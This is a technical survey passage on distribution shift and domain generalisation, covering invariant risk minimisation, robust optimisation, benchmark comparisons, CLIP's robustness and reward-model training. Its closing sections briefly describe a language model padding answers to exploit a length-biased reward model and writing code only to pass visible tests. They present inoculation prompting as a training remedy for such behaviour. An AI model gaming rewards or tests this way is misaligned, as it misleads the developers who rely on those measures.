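Feature alignment trains a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in every domain. The bound above motivates this, because similar feature distributions make $D$ small. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes several versions. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features. MMD matches whole distributions by reducing the maximum mean discrepancy between them. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, and trains the first network to make it fail. C-DANN does the same within each class.

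These methods leave $\lambda$ uncontrolled, and alignment can increase it. Suppose 50% of patients are sick at one hospital and 10% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model predicts "sick" for the same share $p$ of patients at each. Its error is at least $|p-0.5|$ at the first hospital and $|p-0.1|$ at the second, so the average of the two is at least 20%, even if the original scans show the illness perfectly. Matching the feature distributions within each class avoids this problem, but it requires labels, which the deployment hospital doesn't have.

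### How many domains invariance needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM with unlimited data from each domain. In its model, the label shifts the average of some core features by the same amount in every domain. It also shifts the averages of $d_e$ unreliable features, by amounts that vary between domains. If the observed input is a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more than $d_e$ training domains, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, its best solution generally uses the unreliable features.

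A small example shows how the unreliable features pass the test. Two markings on a scan accompany an illness, each with random variation of standard deviation 1. The label shifts both markings, up for sick patients and down for healthy ones. At hospital A it shifts the first by 2 and the second by 1, and at hospital B by 1 and 2. The sum shifts by 3 at both, so it looks invariant. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 98.3% of the time. If the core feature shifts by 1.5 standard deviations, a classifier that uses it alone is right 93.3% of the time, so optimising the objective selects the markings. At a hospital where both shifts are reversed, the classifier that uses the markings is right only 1.7% of the time. Training data from a third hospital, where the sum shifted by 4, would have shown that the sum is not invariant. But real images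 may have hundreds of unreliable features, and ruling them out could take hundreds of training hospitals, which few projects have.

Flexible networks can avoid the penalty in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses core features on inputs near the training domains and every feature elsewhere. With 1,000 unreliable features, it can differ from the best invariant rule on fewer than one in a trillion training inputs, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like an ERM-trained model on nearly every input. If the correlations are reversed strongly enough in that domain, it is wrong on almost all inputs.

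The construction proves that the objective permits such a model, but doesn't prove that training would find one. The theorems also extend to V-REx and similar methods. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that ERM could be expected to do just as well if the training domains were varied enough to cover every future one.

### When the domain itself affects the label

Invariance can also be the wrong goal. If hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, the same X-ray has different label probabilities at each, and in general no features make the hospital irrelevant. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, model the difference instead. Each hospital $e$ gets its own offset, drawn from a bell curve whose width the method estimates along with the network:

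$$\Pr(y=1\mid x,e)=\sigma\big(\beta^{\top}f(x)+\gamma_e\big),\qquad \gamma_e\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. For a new hospital, the model averages over the possible offsets. With $s=2$, a score of 1 means a 73% chance of pneumonia at a typical hospital and about 65% at an unknown one. The predicted class is the same either way, so the benefit lies in learning $f$ without mistaking strict or lenient criteria for a property of the lungs. Slavutsky and Blei report better results than invariant methods in several settings. Their target is average accuracy over new hospitals similar to the old ones, not the worst case.

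If the user knows something about the new domain, the model can use that information directly. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the labelling varies with the domain, pooling all the data without domain information is suboptimal, and ERM with that information can do better. In the example of the two clinics above, a pooled model has to be wrong at one clinic for each patient the clinics label differently, but a model that also receives the clinic's definition can be right at both.

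### Optimisation over a ball of distributions

With one training distribution and no deployment data, a trainer can still use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to minimise the largest risk over a ball, the set of all distributions within a radius $r$ of the training data. The distance is often the Wasserstein distance $d(P,Q)$, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn $P$ into $Q$.

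Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target. The user accepts a training loss up to $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, for a total of $\tau$. The method then looks for the model whose loss exceeds $\tau$ most slowly as the distribution moves away:

$$\min_{f,\,k\ge0}k\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_Q(f)\le\tau+k\,d(Q,\hat P)\ \text{ for every distribution } Q,$$

where $\hat P$ is the training sample. The smallest possible $k$ is called the fragility.

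Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound how far each method's deployment loss can exceed the best achievable. They assume that the loss is bounded and changes by at most $L$ when an example moves by a distance of 1. All three bounds contain a term for the difference between the lowest possible losses in training and deployment, and a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They differ mainly in these terms:

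| Method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,d(P,Q)$ | None |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L\max(d(P,Q)-r,\,0)$ | Largest rise in loss within the ball, for the best training model |
| Robust satisficing | $k\,d(P,Q)$, with $k\le L$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The second term for DRO is at most $Lr$, so when the radius is no larger than the shift, DRO's two terms never add up to more than ERM's one term. The sum is smaller only if the loss of the best training model rises more slowly than the worst rate $L$. A radius larger than the shift increases the second term without reducing the first any further. These are upper limits, so a smaller one doesn't prove a smaller error.

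A simple example from Li and colleagues shows the difference. The decision is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and every training example has $z=1$. ERM chooses $x=1$, with a loss of zero. DRO makes the same choice for any radius below 1, so it adds no protection. For a larger radius it chooses $x=0$, which makes the loss 1 whatever $z$ is. Robust satisficing with $\varepsilon=0.3$ chooses $x=0.7$. If $z$ falls to $-1$ in deployment, the loss is 2 for ERM and 1.7 for robust satisficing. If $z$ stays at 1, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.3 and ERM has none. When $z$ falls, robust satisficing does better than ERM only if the fall exceeds 1.

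Li and colleagues conclude that distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) suits a shift of known size and unknown direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the user badly underestimates the size. In their stock-planning simulation, robust satisficing cost less than DRO in that situation when early orders were cheap. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO cost less when the user overestimated the shift.

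In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) use the same idea to combine trained models when class frequencies may change. A weighted average of models has low fragility if no class has a much larger loss than the others. They report consistently better results than Group DRO and IRM on text data sets with constructed and natural shifts. Most of the evidence on real tabular data, described in the section on diagnosis, is less favourable to robust objectives.

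### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods for generalising to unseen domains under the same conditions. It has seven image data sets, each divided into domains. In PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are sets of animal photographs taken by cameras at different sites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest, trying 20 random combinations of settings per method. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

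The table shows average percentage accuracy on the hidden domains. Settings were chosen using either held-out images from the training domains or labelled images from the hidden domain, which a user would not normally have. MLDG trains the model on simulated domain changes.

| Method | All seven sets, training domains | All seven sets, hidden domain | Coloured MNIST, training domains | Coloured MNIST, hidden domain |
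|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Mixup across domains | 67.1 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 69.1 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule for choosing settings. IRM's lead of 0.3 points in the second column comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six data sets, IRM averaged 69.0%, against 70.7% for ERM. IRM had no advantage on Coloured MNIST when settings were chosen using data from the training domains, because a model that relies on colour scores best on those domains.

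ERM also beat the best published results on four data sets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong image augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. They point out that other methods might improve with the same techniques, so the result casts more doubt on the size of earlier gains than on the methods themselves.

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues, covers natural shifts in text as well as images. According to the summary in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), IRM and several other methods showed no consistent advantage over standard training on WILDS.

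### Newer comparisons

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ERM, with further tuning, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the original DomainBed result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives on motion-sensor data in two settings. No alternative was significantly better than ERM in either setting, and in one, several were significantly worse, mainly with one type of network. ERM++ came closest to an improvement, with a non-significant gain of 0.8 points. Across all the settings tried, it beat plain ERM in only 52.9% of runs.

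*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) used 384 training runs to test a method that rescales features by domain. The full method was less accurate than ERM on all four data sets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The difference was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.125 before adjustment for multiple tests. With four data sets, a two-sided sign test can't give a smaller p-value even if one method is more accurate on all of them, so studies with so few data sets can't settle which method is better in general.

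### Text with an inverted shortcut

Training for invariance can make a large difference in controlled experiments. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on three text tasks: predicting whether a book review is helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and classifying a film plot as a thriller or a romance. With both methods, they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

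The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. The first was inserted words that depended on the label, the second was inserted words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and the third was an existing feature made to match the label by selecting texts. The first and third kinds agreed with the label in 70% of one training domain, 90% of the other and none of the test set. For the second kind, the link between the hidden cause and the inserted words was reversed.

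The table gives the accuracy of ERM and then IRM, in per cent. The last column gives the share of deployment texts in which the shortcut would have to be inverted for IRM to match ERM's average accuracy, if the rest resembled the training data.

| Task and source of the shortcut | Familiar data | Inverted shortcut | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, label | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 | 9% |
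| Reviews, hidden cause | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 | 21% |
| Reviews, selection | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 | 24% |
| News, label | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 10% |
| News, hidden cause | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 20% |
| News, selection | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 36% |
| Films, label | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 | 4% |
| Films, hidden cause | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 | 24% |
| Films, selection | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 | 14% |

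IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM on familiar data and 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the shortcut was inverted. Its gains tended to be larger when the two training domains differed more, and when they did not differ, it behaved like ERM. Adding label noise made ERM rely more on the shortcut but had little effect on IRM.

In one test, models had to tell two professions apart from real biographies, with gender as the shortcut. People had the gender typical of their profession in 99% of biographies in one training domain, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. But for attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below random guessing.

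When the shortcut was an actor's name in a film review, IRM's effect depended on the strength of its penalty. With a penalty strength of 10, IRM raised test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. With a strength of 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%.

### Why controlled tests and benchmarks disagree

Each text experiment has one designated shortcut, whose strength differs between two domains. In the linear analysis by Rosenfeld and colleagues, two domains are enough to rule out one unreliable feature. Because the language model stays fixed, the classifier also has fewer ways than a fully trained network to keep the penalty low while still using the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues name the fixed language model as a limitation, since users commonly train the whole model.

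Natural domains rarely have this structure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in DomainBed datasets other than Coloured MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right. A penalty on unstable relations then has little to remove, and it may discard useful features. Grunenwald and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the domains were natural text genres, but did better when researchers built domains that differed in a known bias.

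The test sets also differ. The text experiments invert the shortcut, which is close to the worst case for ERM, whereas DomainBed tests on a new camera site or drawing style, which leaves many of the old correlations partly intact. A user's situation is closer to the text experiments if they expect a specific correlation to break and have training domains where its strength varies, and closer to DomainBed if they expect only a general change of source.

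### When ERM already learns the invariant rule

Zheng and Teng ask when ERM gives an invariant rule without any penalty. In their regression example, a cause $z_1$ determines $y$ up to noise with variance $b$, and a second feature $z_2$ equals $y$ plus noise with variance $c$. ERM predicts with

$$\hat y=\frac{c}{b+c}\,\gamma z_1+\frac{b}{b+c}\,z_2,$$

where $\gamma z_1$ is the causal prediction. If $b=c$, half of the weight falls on $z_2$. If $c$ is 15 times $b$, only 6% does, so ERM nearly matches the causal rule. It also matches when $y$ has no noise.

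They prove more generally that linear ERM is invariant if the inputs contain all direct causes of the label and the causal relation is linear and the same in every domain. Their example shows that this is not enough when the inputs also include a consequence of the label, such as $z_2$, whose noise varies between domains. The condition is reasonable when the inputs contain no such features.

Zheng and Teng also claim that larger differences between training domains make any estimator approach the invariant rule. Their theorem cannot be right as stated, because it would also cover a model that is wrong in every domain. Their supporting experiment is still informative. They trained on Coloured MNIST with two pairs of domains and tested on images where colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

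| Colour matches the label in training | ERM | IRM | Network that sees no colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The domains in the second pair differ more from each other, but colour is also a weaker predictor there. Colour matches the label in 70% of the images overall, compared with 75% for shape, so ERM's improvement can be explained without invariance. In this experiment, using a training domain where colour carried no information raised ERM's accuracy by 21 points and IRM's by 42, far more than changing the objective did on either pair.

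## Pretraining data and the fine-tuning of large models

Many image and language models now start from a network pretrained on a very large dataset, which is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Pretrained networks often perform better on unfamiliar data than networks trained from scratch. Either broad pretraining teaches rules that carry over to new conditions, or the pretraining data already included those conditions. If the second explanation is right, pretrained networks will still have trouble with conditions missing from the pretraining data.

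### Effective robustness

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images to their captions and released in 2021. To classify an image without further training (zero-shot), CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6.

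Comparing drops can mislead, because models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on shifted test sets too. Researchers therefore fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy for ordinary models. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above that curve:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

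For example, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a CLIP model that scored 68.3% on ImageNet. Ordinary models with that ImageNet score get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. The CLIP model got 44.8%, so its effective robustness, the difference between those two ImageNet-Sketch scores, was about 31 points.

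### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Random subsets of the same data (earlier studies) | None |
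| Learning from captions | Captions against class labels on the same images | None |
| Wording of the test captions | Over a hundred combinations of templates and class names | No more than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of training images | Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Large gain |

The second test used the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags recovered for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A network trained on this text fell on roughly the same curve as one trained on class labels.

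They also tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without text, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection with full captions. Captions therefore seem to matter mainly because they make it easy to assemble a varied training set. The experiments did not identify which property of the images was responsible for the robustness.

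### Removing images that resemble the test

Web collections contain drawings as well as photographs, so CLIP may have been trained on images like those in ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public web collection, compared with only 0.04% in the ImageNet training set.

To measure how much such images helped, they found the most similar ImageNet training image for each test image. They then deleted every LAION image that resembled the test image more closely than this ImageNet image did, and retrained CLIP. Deleting 8.3 million of about 200 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. This was still far above the 14% expected from ordinary models, which means that close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

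Pruning might remove a sketch of a dog from the training set but leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier pruned collection were still renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a set of 57 million images containing almost only photographs. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. The test sets exclude images of the wrong kind, such as photographs in a set of renditions.

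| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not have removed it. Some knowledge carried over from photographs, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

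The two studies are compatible. A network that has seen many photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals may recognise a sketched dog, but one that has seen almost no sketches has much more difficulty. Broad pretraining solves many shifts by including examples of the new condition, much as adding examples to an empty group does. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions reduced performance on photographs by less than one point. The best proportion is less certain, because the paper's text gives it as one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per photograph.

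### Distortions that the web does not contain

However, the coverage of the pretraining data cannot explain everything. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that older robustness tests that use blur and noise are no longer new to web-trained models. They designed six artificial distortions that should be very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small pictures of other things, and compared 58 image models with 19 people on a 16-class task.

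The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three. But a large CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 99.8% on clean images and only 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on photographs covered with stickers. Training on the same distortions raised the last two figures to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained usable information. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models succeed partly by using the background, which would be a weakness when the background is misleading.

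*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared CLIP variants on images with altered backgrounds and found that larger models were not reliably more robust, while models trained on curated data relied less on the background. The best variant averaged 56.8% accuracy. Weaknesses can also come from outside the training images. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traced CLIP's sensitivity to random pixel noise largely to the constants used to rescale pixel values, and found that changing those constants improved robustness.

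### Failures that pretraining cannot fix

Pretraining helps when deployment contains something that the fine-tuning data lack. It helps much less when those data contain a misleading correlation, according to Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They prove this for logistic regression. Suppose that all fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace $W$, and that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from pretrained weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then reaches

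$$\hat w=w^*+\text{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first part, $w^*$, depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the component of the pretrained weights that acts on directions absent from those data. If every fine-tuning photograph shows a daytime scene, the network's response to darkness comes from pretraining. If 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, the data contain every combination of animal and setting, so they determine how much weight the indoor or outdoor setting gets, regardless of pretraining.

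Experiments on modified ImageNet images were consistent with this. Pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to upside-down images and to tints that were missing from the fine-tuning data. They had almost none when a tint that had predicted the class in fine-tuning no longer did, or when class frequencies changed.

This division suggests relying on pretraining for variety and keeping the fine-tuning set small enough to balance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a network to recognise hair colour on only 64 balanced portraits from CelebA, and it was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole biased data set of over 160,000.

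### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Fine-tuning can also reduce the robustness gained from pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. Results on ImageNetV2 fit this pattern. Zero-shot CLIP has a clear advantage on that dataset, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning them on ImageNet, and none had an effective robustness above 1.8 points. The models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

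The theorem above does not rule out such damage in deeper networks, because it covers only one layer. Fine-tuning that layer leaves its pretrained response to directions absent from the fine-tuning data unchanged. In a deeper network, layers that respond to familiar inputs also process unfamiliar ones, and changing one layer can leave it mismatched with another.

A toy network shows how. It computes one internal feature, $h=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and outputs $vh$. The input $x_1$ is a cue visible by day, $x_2$ is a cue visible only at night, and the correct output is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has found the right feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$. The new last layer starts at $v=0$, and all fine-tuning examples come from daytime, so $x_2=0$.

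Full fine-tuning changes both $v$ and $b_1$ until their product is 1. With squared loss and very small steps, it stops at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. It doesn't change $b_2$, so the network responds too weakly at night. Training only the last layer sets $v=1$ and leaves the feature unchanged.

| Training method | Response to the day cue | Response to the night cue |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.79 |
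| Last layer only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two networks' weights | 1.01 | 0.89 |

The ranking reverses if the pretrained feature is poor. With $b_1=0.5$, training only the last layer doubles $v$ to fit the daytime data, which also doubles the response at night. Full fine-tuning gives a night response of 0.94. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that full fine-tuning is also usually more accurate on familiar data. A compromise is to train the last layer first and then the whole network, which they say improves both robustness and accuracy in some cases. In the first example the second step would change nothing, because the first already brings the loss to zero.

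Weight averaging is another compromise. The user keeps a copy of the network from before fine-tuning, with weights $\theta_0$, and mixes it with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

CLIP makes this easy because its caption-based classifier provides a usable last layer before any fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2022 that averaging the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models raised accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet while keeping accuracy on ImageNet high. The averaged model runs as fast as a single network, and trying several values of the mixing weight $\alpha$ requires no extra training. Choosing $\alpha$ well requires some shifted data, because validation data similar to the fine-tuning set can't be used to measure how much accuracy fine-tuning has lost on other distributions.

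None of these choices removes a spurious correlation from the fine-tuning data. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups does, but it needs group labels.

### Whitening the features

A linear probe is a linear classifier on top of a network's features. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) propose whitening the features, which requires no group labels. Whitening centres the features and replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, each with a variance of 1.

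This removes the advantage that the large spurious feature had in Puli and colleagues' linear example, where it needed only a small weight. If the combinations have variances $\lambda_k$ before whitening and $v_k$ is the weight on each one after rescaling it to a variance of 1, the squared length of the original weights is

$$\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the background needs only one-fifth of the bird's weight to have the same influence on the score, so its L2 penalty is 0.04 when the bird's is 1. After whitening, both penalties are 1. For centred data, logistic regression on whitened features with an L2 penalty is the same as logistic regression on the original features with a penalty on large scores, which is one of the losses that Puli and colleagues tested.

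Holstege and colleagues also calculate the weights for a simple model with many noise features. In their simulation settings, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is five times as large as the core feature. Their formula for very large samples implies that the spurious feature contributes about 2% as much to the score as the core feature.

On real data, they fine-tuned the whole network with ERM before fitting the probe. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and gave a significant gain on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words do not produce a feature with a large spread. Scaling each feature separately did 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds, since it leaves the correlations between features in place.

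Whitening should use a regularised estimate of the covariances. When there are about as many features as examples, plain whitening greatly magnifies combinations of features that hardly vary, and the classifier can use these to memorise the training set. Whitening can also do harm if the core feature has the largest spread.

### Reward models as classifiers

The same problems arise when developers train language models on human judgements. A survey by Liu and colleagues connects fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to ERM. In RLHF, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. A language model then learns to write answers with high scores.

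Let $a_i^+$ be the preferred answer to prompt $x_i$ and $a_i^-$ the rejected one. The usual loss for the reward model $r$ is

$$\hat R(r)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i^+)-r(x_i,a_i^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training a reward model on pairwise preferences is ERM with the logistic loss. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, and its label records which answer the annotator chose. The margin is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. As in any ERM objective, no term represents why the annotator preferred an answer.

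### Answer length as a spurious feature

Annotators may have good reason to prefer long answers, which often contain more information. Length is still a spurious feature if the developer wants useful answers, because padding adds length without information, but it is a core feature if the aim is only to predict what annotators choose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators chose the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the more correct answer in 750, and that the two features are independent given their choice. With unlimited data of this kind, the reward model that minimises the loss gives correctness a weight of $\ln3=1.10$ and length a weight of $\ln(7/3)=0.85$, where each feature is $+1$ or $-1$. It still gives a higher reward to the more correct answer in every pair, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as if it ignored length. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind would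 therefore not reveal the problem. But a language model that pads the shorter answer until it is the longer one gains 1.7 points of reward, more than half of the 2.2 points it would gain by making the less correct answer the more correct one. Padding is easier, so training against this reward model can produce a distribution of answers in which length no longer indicates quality.

Developers can break the correlation in the data in two ways:

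- Balanced pairs: keep all 300 pairs in which the shorter answer won and a random 300 of the other 700. Length then predicts the preference only half the time, and its weight falls to zero. Weights of 1.67 and 0.71 have the same effect without discarding pairs.
- Added counterexamples: take 400 good answers, pad each with repetition, and record the original as preferred. The shorter answer now wins in 700 of 1,400 pairs.

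Balancing also removes the legitimate part of the preference for length, unless the model can detect completeness directly. Adding counterexamples avoids discarding human judgements, but if they all use one style of padding, that style can become a new spurious feature. For example, a reward model that has learned to reject repeated sentences may still reward unnecessary lists.

### Annotator disagreement as label noise

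Two annotators often disagree about which answer is better. If each pair has one right answer and both annotators make independent errors at the same rate, agreement on 68% of pairs implies an error rate of 20%, because $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Symmetric errors keep the order of the answers, as they do with classes, but they shrink the differences in reward. If careful judges would prefer an answer 95% of the time, annotators with this error rate would choose it 77% of the time, and the ideal difference in reward would fall from 2.9 to 1.2.

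Filtering can reduce such noise. Keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree would retain 52% of them and lower the error rate from 20% to 1.5%. A majority vote would keep every pair but lower the error rate only to 10.4%.

Keeping only unanimous judgements can make preference data worse when annotators share a bias. If three annotators each independently prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one 60% of the time, 77% of their unanimous judgements on such pairs would be wrong. Filtering by the loss of a length-biased reward model would, like small-loss selection, tend to discard pairs in which the shorter answer was better. Developers should check a sample of the rejected pairs by length before discarding them. Some disagreement reflects different values rather than errors, and in those cases no filter can recover a single true label.

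### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour runs through all the examples, so no balanced subset exists. Inoculation prompting leaves the answers unchanged and edits the prompts:

1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the fine-tuning answers, such as code written only to pass the visible tests.
2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for this behaviour.
3. Fine-tune on the original answers with the usual loss.
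4. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

Fine-tuning on example answers is also ERM, with the negative log-probability of the recorded text as the loss. Suppose a model shows the unwanted behaviour with a probability of 5% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss due to that behaviour is 3.0 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Training raises the model's score for the behaviour in proportion to one minus its probability, so adding the instruction reduces this factor from 0.95 to 0.10. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training changes the model less and is less likely to make the behaviour a general habit.

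Two papers described the method in October 2025, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers and colleagues. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English, but still in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they elicited the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning, as the calculation would predict.

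Unlike balancing, this remedy needs no examples that lack the unwanted behaviour, but someone has to recognise and describe the behaviour. The model may still show the behaviour when a user asks for it, so a developer should test the finished model both with and without such requests.

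## Checking whether a remedy has worked

A remedy has worked if the model does better in deployment than an equally well-trained ERM model would. Published scores are seldom enough to establish this, because ERM baselines differ so much. A remedy that scores 85% on the worst Waterbirds group would be far ahead of some baselines and level with others.

### A fair comparison

1. Set aside a test set from the deployment distribution, with enough examples of every group, and use it only once, at the end.
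2. Give ERM and the remedy the same pretrained network, data augmentation and rule for early stopping.
3. Try equally many random combinations of settings for each, and choose between them by the same measure on the same validation set.
4. Retrain both winners with several random seeds.
5. Report average and worst-group accuracy for both, with the spread over seeds.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 16 combinations of settings and three seeds for each method in its benchmark, SubpopBench. This gives each method the same number of trials, but not the same amount of computation. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its version of Just Train Twice (JTT) takes five to six times as much computation to train as ERM, so the same computation would be enough to try at least five times as many settings with ERM.

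Their benchmark, SpuCo, also shows why step 2 matters. With a pretrained network, three versions of ERM reached 65.7%, 74.9% and 80.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Joshi and colleagues attribute the poor ERM scores in earlier work to a lack of augmentation and early stopping. Pretraining made an even larger difference. Group balancing, a sampling form of reweighting, scored 88.1% with a pretrained network and 50.6% without one, which is about the level of guessing. If only the remedy starts from a better network, its measured gain includes the benefit of pretraining.

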